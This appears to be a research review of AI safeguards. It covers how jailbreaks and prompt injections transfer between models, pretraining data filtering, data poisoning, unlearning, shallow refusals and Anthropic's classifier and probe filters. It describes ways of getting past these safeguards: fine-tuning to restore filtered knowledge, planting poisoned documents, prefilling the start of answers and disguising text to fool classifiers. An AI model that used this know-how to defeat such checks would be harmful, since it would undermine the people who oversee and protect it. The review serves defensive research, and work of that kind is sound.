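The automatic judge counted too many replies as non-refusals. In a sample from all 150 models, it counted 55%, while human readers counted 30%. If the judge made the same mistakes on similar replies, it could have exaggerated the agreement between models with the same base model. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 replies from four models by hand. With their labels, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.156, though the 95% interval was wide (0.036 to 0.294).

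### Weaknesses that carry over

Models with a common ancestor share many weaknesses. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreaks developed on a released model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models. This agrees with the high correlation between models that share a base model. But the released models had already been through safety training, so their descendants may have inherited weaknesses from that stage as well as from pretraining.

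Peng, Deng and colleagues (2027) found in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* that some weaknesses of open-weight models also appear in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), weaknesses are especially similar among models from the same developer.

The most detailed figures across companies come from a public competition in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against one model and replayed them on others. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. The rates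 for attacks that had beaten Opus are based on only 44 attacks, and they may be inflated because participants could adapt a successful attack for other models. Prompt injection also tests whose instructions a model follows, which is different from whether it refuses a harmful request.

These findings are consistent with those of Chang and colleagues. Even their models from different data and different runs had a correlation of 0.779, so strong attacks could still work on many models. But the findings make it unlikely that the weaknesses of large models are mostly accidents of a single run.

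Similar training data may be one reason attacks carry over between models, but companies also use similar model designs and training methods. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight models with up to 70 billion weights. Jailbreaks carried over more predictably between models that represented ordinary prompts in similar ways, and this relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made their representations more alike and helped jailbreaks carry over. This is evidence that similar representations help attacks carry over, but it doesn't separate the effect of the training data from other causes of similarity.

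### A test for large models

To settle whether training data decides which attacks work on large models, researchers would have to pretrain several models on each of two very different corpora, give them all the same safety training, and compare which prompts each model fails on. One corpus could be ordinary web text. The other could leave out code, all languages but English, or the dangerous subjects that a developer might filter out.

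If the training text decides which attacks work, models from separate runs on the same corpus should share vulnerabilities almost as closely as models built from the same base model, and models trained on different corpora should share far fewer. If the run matters as much as it does in small models, even models trained on the same corpus should differ noticeably. If all the models share most of their vulnerabilities whatever their corpus, that would point to a cause other than differences in data, such as the models' design or safety training. The kinds of prompt that fail would also be evidence, since a model trained on no code, for example, should respond differently to attacks that depend on code.

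Such an experiment would take a lot of computing, but it is possible. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights, differing only in their starting weights. Each model took about 15,000 chip-hours on A100s. At that rate, three runs on each of two corpora would take about 90,000 chip-hours, or roughly four days on a thousand chips. Researchers could use less computing to check whether differences between runs still matter at that size by giving the ten existing models the same safety training. They could test the effect of very different corpora separately with 1-billion-weight models, which took Chang and colleagues about 745 hours each to pretrain on newer H200 chips.

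## Would control over the training data close the openings?

Swapping one broad web corpus for another barely changed which jailbreaks worked on Chang and colleagues' small models. A developer can make a bigger change by removing a whole subject from the corpus before training. If a model's stored knowledge exposes it to attack, keeping that knowledge out should work better than training the model to withhold it, because no prompt can recover a fact the model never learned.

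Su and colleagues' argument about pretraining guarantees nothing when harmful text is rare enough in the corpus, so removing such text would also weaken their argument. But filtering can't stop every attack. For example, a developer would have to remove ordinary conversation to keep a model from guessing a stranger's city from their slang. Researchers have mostly tested filters on specialized subjects, such as the biology someone might need to make a weapon.

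### How a filtering pipeline works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, documented a four-step filtering pipeline of this kind in detail. They wanted a model with little knowledge of biological threats, and measured its knowledge with questions on related biology that was safe to publish.

1. **Word list.** A language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subject. The researchers kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, with general biology papers accounting for the rest. This left 6,178 terms.
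2. **Classifier.** Any document with at least two of the terms went to a small language model trained on 198,184 labeled examples. It estimated the probability that each part of the document was about the unwanted subject.
3. **Threshold.** The researchers removed a document if any part scored above 0.0105, so an estimated probability of just over 1% was enough.
4. **Retraining.** They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text.

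The whole filtering pipeline added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, because searching for words takes little computation and only 8.42% of the pretraining documents had enough listed terms to need the classifier. But a developer who finds a hole in the filter after training has to train the model again, which is expensive. The project's pretraining runs came under a $476,000 computing contract.

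In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, which was about 34.5 million of 410 million documents. On test documents, the list caught 98% of those on the unwanted subject, and 44% of what it flagged was really on that subject. But such documents made up more than a third of the test set, and they are much rarer on the web. When the researchers used the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, it removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If that is roughly the true share, the word list had these effects:

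| Type of document | In the corpus | Removed by the word list |
|---|---|---|
| On the unwanted subject | 3.9 million | 3.8 million (98%) |
| Everything else | 406.1 million | 30.7 million (7.6%) |

Even with a false-positive rate of only 7.6%, 89% of the removed documents were harmless. Most were probably about ordinary biology and medicine, where the listed terms also occur. The list would still have missed about 69,000 documents on the unwanted subject.

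### Effects on knowledge and general ability

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with extra scientific text in the last 50 billion. They tested the models' hazardous knowledge in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the model saw all four answers, and the researchers had removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the other test, they measured how probable the model found each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. Guessing gives about 25% on either test.

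| Filter | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing when the answers were scored separately, but only about half of it on multiple choice. Some of the remaining advantage may come from ruling out wrong answers. General ability didn't suffer noticeably. The small differences between filters could easily be chance, because each row describes a single training run.

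Anthropic got a smaller effect in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in general knowledge, coding or prose. They describe this as a 33% reduction because guessing gives 25%:

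(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The filtered model therefore kept two thirds of an advantage that was small to begin with.

The researchers' comparison of classifiers shows how hard it is to predict whether a filter will work. They tested several on harmful and harmless documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 accounts for both missed documents and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1). A much smaller trained model scored 0.94, and they chose it to scan the corpus because Sonnet was too expensive. But when they used Sonnet to double-check the smaller model's decisions, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazard questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the model-written test documents.

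### Removing tokens or weights instead of documents

A page about genetically modified crops might contain one sentence about vaccines. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole page, while a token filter can remove just that sentence.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared the two approaches on models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Models that small have too little knowledge for a test of dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their classifier labeled each token using the text on both sides of it. Neither version of their method trained the model to predict medical tokens. One left those tokens in the model's input, and the other replaced them with a blank marker.

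They expressed the results as a compute slowdown. For the largest models, replacing medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with less than 1/7,000 of the training compute. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and lost only a little ability in biology.

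Mislabeled tokens are a serious problem for this method. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding a few more errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks slightly medical, but this also removes more harmless text.

Another approach works better when some labels are missing. The developer trains on everything but stores the unwanted knowledge in weights that can be removed later. In Shilov, Cloud and colleagues' *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the developer updates only a small reserved set of weights when training on documents labeled as covering the unwanted subject, and sets those weights to zero after training.

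Shilov and colleagues first tried this on a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. Once the reserved weights had specialized in Spanish, training on unlabeled Spanish text mostly adjusted those weights too. But two languages are much easier to separate than safe and dangerous biology. In a more realistic test on Wikipedia, the method removed biology better than filtering did for the same level of general knowledge, but used about 5% more computing.

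Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted subject its own removable module. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. When half of the training data had no labels, the model without its modules had as much knowledge of the restricted subjects as an unfiltered model has after 60% of its training. With ordinary filtering, the figure was 85%, because a filter treats unlabeled text as harmless. With complete labels, the modules worked about as well as filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights.

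A company could turn on the virology module for approved researchers and leave it off for everyone else, or delete it before releasing the weights. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model but ties it to a special marker. Training teaches the model to answer hazardous questions after the marker and refuse them without it, and the developer never uses the marker in deployment. This may preserve more useful science, but Chen and colleagues object to related methods because the model still learns the harmful material, which a jailbreak might recover.

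### How much retraining undoes a filter

Anyone with an open-weight model can try to teach it the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of papers about biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards tested in the study. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid a leading post-training safeguard but didn't restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that filtering had prevented the models from learning much of the material.

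The attack was still small in absolute terms, using about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be the main obstacle. The makers of their threat-related dataset and its test questions reported spending over $200,000 on that and similar material. The protection therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to assemble the data the filter removed.

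Maiwald and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker already has the data. They trained models on protein sequences, much as language models train on text, and left out proteins from viruses. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost no more than about $80 in computing, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

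A developer can try to make relearning slower. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the corpus and then used some of them for negative training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much medical text models with about 1 billion weights then needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Unlearning, in the second row, is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model.

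| Protection | Added loss on medical questions before the attack | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with negative training | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Unlearning made the model appear to have the least knowledge before the attack, yet it added little resistance. Testing a model's knowledge on release is therefore a poor guide to how quickly someone can retrain it. Negative training multiplied the required text by 20, and the advantage was larger for bigger models (only threefold at 113 million weights). But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of such a model's pretraining data. After a longer attack, the model with negative training also did at least as well on medical questions as the token-filtered one.

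These amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, probably in part because the studies measured different things. A model can quickly learn the style and common vocabulary of medical papers, which improves its predictions, without learning enough facts to answer specialist questions.

### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. A safeguard added after pretraining made models worse at using the supplied facts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the facts in the prompt.

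This matters more now that many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find a dangerous fact by searching, a person usually can too, so the model adds little. That argument is persuasive for single facts but less so for work that involves finding and combining many papers, which a model can do much faster than a novice.

A model's ability to use material in its prompt can even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and give approved scientists access to a database of the restricted material for the model to read.

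### Whether a model needs some harmful text

Some researchers think a model has to understand harmful text to avoid producing it. O'Brien et al. discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini et al. and Li et al., in which filtering out toxic text sometimes left models easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien's team also tested some of Maini's models and found the filtered ones were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior.

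The researchers suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for general tendencies, because a model can compose an insult from ordinary words but can't state an obscure laboratory finding it has never read. This explanation fits the results so far, but they offer it only as a hypothesis.

Image generators provide some evidence that control over the training data would not fully close the openings. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained on no images labeled unsafe still produced unsafe pictures, 23.1% of the time when the training data were real photographs. The problem persisted under stricter definitions of "safe", so images that the filter missed can't fully explain it. Later fine-tuning on safe images alone made unsafe output more common.

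Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering interferes with refusals. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then asked them new questions of both kinds. The model whose pretraining data had medical tokens replaced refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So filtering doesn't have to make a model harder to correct, but whether it does depends on the method.

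The researchers suspect that the token-filtered model learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. But filtered models, lacking medical knowledge, had trouble distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease, so a developer couldn't readily train them to refuse questions about only one of the two.

### Overlapping subjects and inferred knowledge

Much of the knowledge behind a dangerous project also has ordinary scientific uses. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering that targeted medical knowledge raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27, on biology questions by 0.44 and on general questions by 0.03, so the loss rose about a third as much in biology as in medicine. Chen and colleagues likewise found that an overly strict weapons filter mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no way to separate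 two abilities that overlap enough.

Adding false information didn't help either. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite papers on biological threats to include subtle or glaring errors, then mixed the results into the training data. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard questions. The researchers think the papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

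A capable model might also work out what its developer withheld. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unanswered question, along with whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford recall an early example of a model learning from very little data, when OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

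In experiments so far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size. This seems encouraging, but the filtered models may still be improving, only more slowly. When Maiwald and colleagues enlarged their models, the filtered model's predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered model's. A large enough filtered model could therefore know as much about a withheld subject as a smaller unfiltered one. The largest language models in these experiments had about 7 billion weights, so we can't tell from them whether the leading models would infer much more.

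### Removing duplicates

Preventing memorization requires a different kind of filter, because the text is often harmless and the problem is how many times the model sees it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in the C4 corpus. When models trained on such data wrote without a prompt, over 1% of their output was copied word for word from the training data. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about a tenth as often and needed no more training to reach the same accuracy.

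Later results were less impressive. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that removing duplicates reduced memorization, but noted that no practical method finds every copy in hundreds of gigabytes of text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that removing duplicates from the Pythia models' training data only slightly reduced the total amount of text that attackers could extract. The study attributes this to a deduplication method that was too coarse, which suggests that the method missed passages repeated inside otherwise different documents.

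Small edits also defeat a search for exact copies. *Merlin* (2026) cites a finding that near-duplicates add to memorization at about 0.8 times the rate of exact duplicates. If a passage appears on 100 pages with slightly different wording, an exact search may find none of them to remove, and the model will memorize the passage roughly as well as if it had seen 80 identical copies. A developer that removes near-duplicates risks deleting similar but distinct texts, such as legal forms or successive editions of a textbook.

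Even a perfect search for duplicates would normally leave one copy of everything. Removing duplicates should therefore do more to prevent memorization of a famous novel than of a phone number. A model sometimes memorizes text that occurs in only one document, so personal details need a separate filter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that removed exact and near-duplicates to limit memorization and deleted sensitive personal information from all of its pretraining data. The developer also filtered out sexual content and plans more specific detection of individual harms.

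### Screening for planted text

A filter for dangerous subjects won't necessarily catch poisoned documents, which can look like ordinary technical writing. Screening for them also has to be extremely thorough. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a trigger that made models produce gibberish, and the Olmo 3 corpus has 3.87 billion. A program that wrongly flagged one document in a thousand would flag 3.9 million harmless ones. The developer could delete them all and lose only 0.1% of the corpus. But if the program caught 90% of the poisoned documents, an attacker could plant 2,500 so that about 250 got through.

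Current detectors may do much worse than that. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 harmless ones and tried three programs that look for unusual text, as well as a language model that judged each example. Most versions of these defenses detected no poison, because the poisoned examples were well written and on topic. About one example in 50 was poisoned in this small fine-tuning dataset. Finding a few hundred poisoned pages among billions should be harder.

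*Phantom Transfer* (2026) also found that poison can survive defenses that filter the data. In one of these defenses, a language model samples up to 1,000 examples and looks for a suspicious theme, then checks every example in the dataset for that theme. If only 250 planted pages were hidden in a web corpus, a sample that size would almost certainly contain none of them.

Looking for patterns across many documents may work better than judging each one separately, because poisoned examples have to push the model in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (2026) uses this idea to filter collections of captioned images without needing an estimate of how much poison they contain. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test setups, but it also removed harmless examples from clean collections, and attackers who know how it works can adapt. Removing duplicates may stop an attacker who repeats a few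 passages thousands of times, as in Graf and colleagues' experiments, but it would be less effective against the varied documents that Hu and colleagues generated.

Developers can also keep provenance records of where each document came from, when they collected it and how they changed it. If the records include hashes, developers can detect later changes to a document. If a website turns out to be malicious, they can use the records to find which documents to remove and which models were trained on them. The records can't show whether a page was already malicious when the crawler collected it. Removing the poison from the corpus also doesn't remove it from a finished model, and Graf and colleagues warn that the developer may have to retrain from scratch.

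### What laws and official guidance require

The main legal requirements on training data concern disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed public summary" of their training content, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. The European Commission's AI Office issued a template for the summary in July 2025. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the template is meant to help companies comply and to support the enforcement of copyright and data protection law.

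A company must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than when the model goes on sale in the EU. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* describes the template as a minimum, with less detail required for licensed data. The duty began on August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents, test models and order corrections. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

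A company can accurately summarize its training data without checking any of it for planted text. The summary may help outsiders notice that a model learned from an unreliable source, but it may also help an attacker decide where to publish.

The AI Act addresses poisoning directly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect attempts to manipulate training data. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

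California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, also requires disclosure. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether they include copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. The law doesn't require developers to clean their data, and it sets no standard for detecting poisoned data.

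Official security guidance goes further but isn't binding. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI joined partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in publishing advice on AI data security. It lists maliciously modified data as a major risk and covers expired domains and badly timed copies of Wikipedia, the weaknesses that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. It recommends that organizations track where their data comes from, use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, and check data for malicious material before training on it.

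## Can safeguards added after pretraining close the openings?

Filtering a subject out of the corpus withholds it from everyone, including the doctors and security engineers who need it. A developer may prefer to leave the knowledge in the model and control who can use it. If safeguards can do that reliably, the breadth of the pretraining data is not a reason to restrict it.

Anthropic takes this approach with its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, so anyone can use it, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. Fable therefore contains the same dangerous knowledge as Mythos, and only the safeguards keep the public from it.

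A developer can try to erase knowledge from a finished model, train the model to refuse more reliably, or put filters around it. Filters have the best results so far, but they work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model.

### Unlearning

Pretraining lowers the penalty for mispredicting the corpus. Unlearning raises that penalty on a chosen set of text, called the forget set, and usually keeps it low on a retain set of things the model should still know. One common version adjusts the weights to minimize

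(penalty on the retain set) − λ × (penalty on the forget set)

where λ is a positive number that sets how strongly to push.

The penalty has no upper limit. It is 0.22 when a model gives a forbidden fact a probability of 0.8, 6.9 at 0.001, and 20.7 at one in a billion. No user would notice the difference between the last two probabilities, but the formula still rewards the change, which alters weights that also serve other purposes. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods for agents, warns that methods that change the weights can badly damage a model's general ability. Some developers instead fine-tune the model to reply that it doesn't know, or confine the changes to a small set of added weights.

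Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for example by altering the prompt or editing the model's activations. They do less damage, but the knowledge may remain in the model even when the output is suppressed.

A quiz alone can't show whether a model has lost a fact or only stopped stating it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests this by applying unlearning to a set of facts, retraining the model on some of them, and quizzing it on the rest. The facts must be unrelated, so that learning some doesn't help the model guess the others. If the model can then answer questions about the facts it wasn't retrained on, they must have remained in its weights.

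Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 80% of four-choice questions correctly before unlearning and 25% afterward, which is no better than guessing. Someone retrains it on half of the facts, and it then correctly answers 70% of the questions about the other half. It has recovered (70 − 25) / (80 − 25), or 82%, of the accuracy it seemed to have lost. Deeb and Roger found that this kind of retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy in the models of that time.

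Newer results are not much more encouraging. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, unlearning added little resistance to retraining. *K-Bench* also criticizes developers of weight-based methods for assuming that answers to quiz questions reveal all the knowledge left in a model. That assumption is especially doubtful for agents, which may use a fact during a task without being asked about it.

Unlearning may still stop casual users of a hosted model, who can't retrain it, but refusals and filters can stop those users too. Unlearning adds little protection to open-weight models, where developers have few other options.

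### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training can be similarly superficial. A refusal often begins with a phrase such as "I can't help with that". Even a base model will usually go on refusing after those words, because that is how refusals continue in its pretraining data. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its aim by changing only how a reply begins.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied base and safety-trained versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2. They found that safety training had mainly affected the first few tokens of the reply.

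Suppose that 90% of a base model's replies to harmful requests begin by complying, and 95% of those go on to give a harmful answer. Training that changes only how replies begin might cut the 90% to 0.1% and leave the 95% unchanged. The model would then give harmful answers to about 0.1% of harmful requests made without an attack, down from about 86%, which would be an excellent test result. But an attacker who got the model to begin complying would still have a 95% chance of getting a harmful answer.

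One remedy is to train on replies that begin with harmful content and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the first few tokens of a reply can change. A company could use it to protect refusals when customers fine-tune a hosted model, but someone who has the weights can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

The order of the training examples may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a method that introduces safety examples in stages. The researchers measured how far training had lowered the probability of each of the first 128 tokens in 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, the total reduction was about three times as large as with standard preference tuning. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has typically faded, the average reduction rose from 3.3 to 9.0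 on the paper's scale. The models also became more resistant to attacks that supply the start of the answer. But the unsafe answers resembled the training data, so the measurements don't show how well the method works on unfamiliar kinds of harm.

A model may still recognize harm long after the point where it would normally refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through an answer, and examined the model's activations there. The later the marker appeared, the more clearly these activations distinguished a harmful answer from a harmless one. Activations at the ordinary words of the answer gave a much weaker signal. Aziz and colleagues found a similar gap in rare languages between recognizing harm and refusing. In both cases, a developer could use what the model already detects without teaching it anything new about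 harm.

### Drift back toward pretraining

Retraining a model often weakens its refusals, even when nobody intends it to. Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain this by treating the model as a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives their measure of how well a model compresses a dataset D:

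compression rate = H(D) / (the model's average penalty on D)

H(D) is the entropy, the lowest average penalty any predictor could achieve. A perfect model scores 1, as does the model that matched the corpus in the "The bank was" example. The overconfident model in that example scores 0.68 / 1.03, or 0.66.

Ji and colleagues conclude that when further training disturbs a model, its compression rate on each earlier dataset, a measure of its fit to that data, changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus has about 120 times as many tokens as the two rounds of supervised fine-tuning that followed. If this relationship held exactly, retraining would change the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about 120 times as much as its fit to the corpus. The model would seem to spring back toward its pretraining, which Ji and colleagues call elasticity. In their experiments,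 the effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

The theory also predicts a rebound, in which models with more safety training revert faster. In the experiments, models trained on more well-behaved examples started out better but deteriorated faster when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad ones. This complicates the case for deeper safety training. Extending refusals further into a reply may help against prompts, but it doesn't follow that the refusals will survive retraining. (The word "deep" also has two meanings here, since Qi and colleagues measure how far into a reply the training has an effect, and the rebound concerns how far training has moved the model from its starting point.)

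The theory depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and because of the cost, Ji and colleagues did not test it through full pretraining and later training. A simpler explanation is that safety training makes small changes to the weights, which are easy to reverse. Both explanations fit O'Brien and colleagues' report that such safeguards fail quickly under hostile fine-tuning.

### Reasoning about the rules

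OpenAI's deliberative alignment method has a model consider written safety rules before it answers. This could in principle address both narrow coverage and shallow refusals, because the model evaluates a request before choosing the first words of its answer.

The evidence is favorable but doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In December 2025, OpenAI tested its GPT-5.2 models on known jailbreaks, leaving out prompts that all its models already handled safely. The version that reasons before answering did better than its predecessor. The instant version did worse than its predecessor, though OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the automated grader. In 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger gain on its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, where GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new robustness training techniques, which may or may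 not involve more reasoning about policy.

Astra's failure rate of 8.5% is about a fifth of Sol's, but an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. OpenAI therefore combines refusals with classifiers and later review of how people used the model.

Developers can also filter text with a model that reasons about rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, evaluated in its *Technical Report* (2025), classify text by whether it complies with a written policy they are given, so a company can change the policy without training a new filter.

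### How a filter works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trained filters against jailbreaks. The developer writes a constitution, a set of rules on which content is harmful and which is acceptable. Language models use the rules to generate many examples of both. The developer varies these examples, adds a large pool of harmless text, and trains two classifiers. One checks prompts, and the other checks each reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. When a new threat appears, the developer can revise the constitution and generate new training data.

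An output classifier can catch harmful text no matter how the attacker got the model to produce it. It works against many-shot jailbreaking, for example. The proofs that some prompt must elicit harmful text from a model don't cover output classifiers.

The original filters increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also found that attackers could evade them by disguising text so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful on its own. The disguises made the model less useful, with two of them cutting Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. But the loss varied between disguises, so attackers could probably find some that weaken the model less.

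Anthropic's answer was a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To reduce the cost, the researchers screened every exchange with a smaller classifier and sent only suspicious ones to the larger one. The small classifier costs about a third as much and passes on about 10% of exchanges. Relative to running the large classifier on everything, the cost is about

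1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the protected model has already computed:

score = w·a + b

Here, a is the list of activations at a token, and w and b are learned during training. A probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. Because it sends only 5.5% of exchanges on to the next stage, the total computation falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure.

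The probe has to score a reply before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations might begin with the same innocent chemistry question before one of them turns harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to rate the shared opening as half suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight to the passages it scored as most suspicious. Rating the opening as harmless then incurred little penalty in training, but a confident false alarm still incurred a large one. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the best version had an attack success rate of about 1.4%.

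Wei and colleagues called for filters as capable as the models they protect. A probe comes close to this while adding little computation, because it uses the model's own activations. If the model has understood a disguised request, the probe may be able to detect the meaning even when a small separate classifier would miss it. The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either one alone.

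### What the filters stop and what they cost

Anthropic paid outside testers to find jailbreaks that would get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counts as serious in the table if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Filter system | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Real queries refused |
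|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

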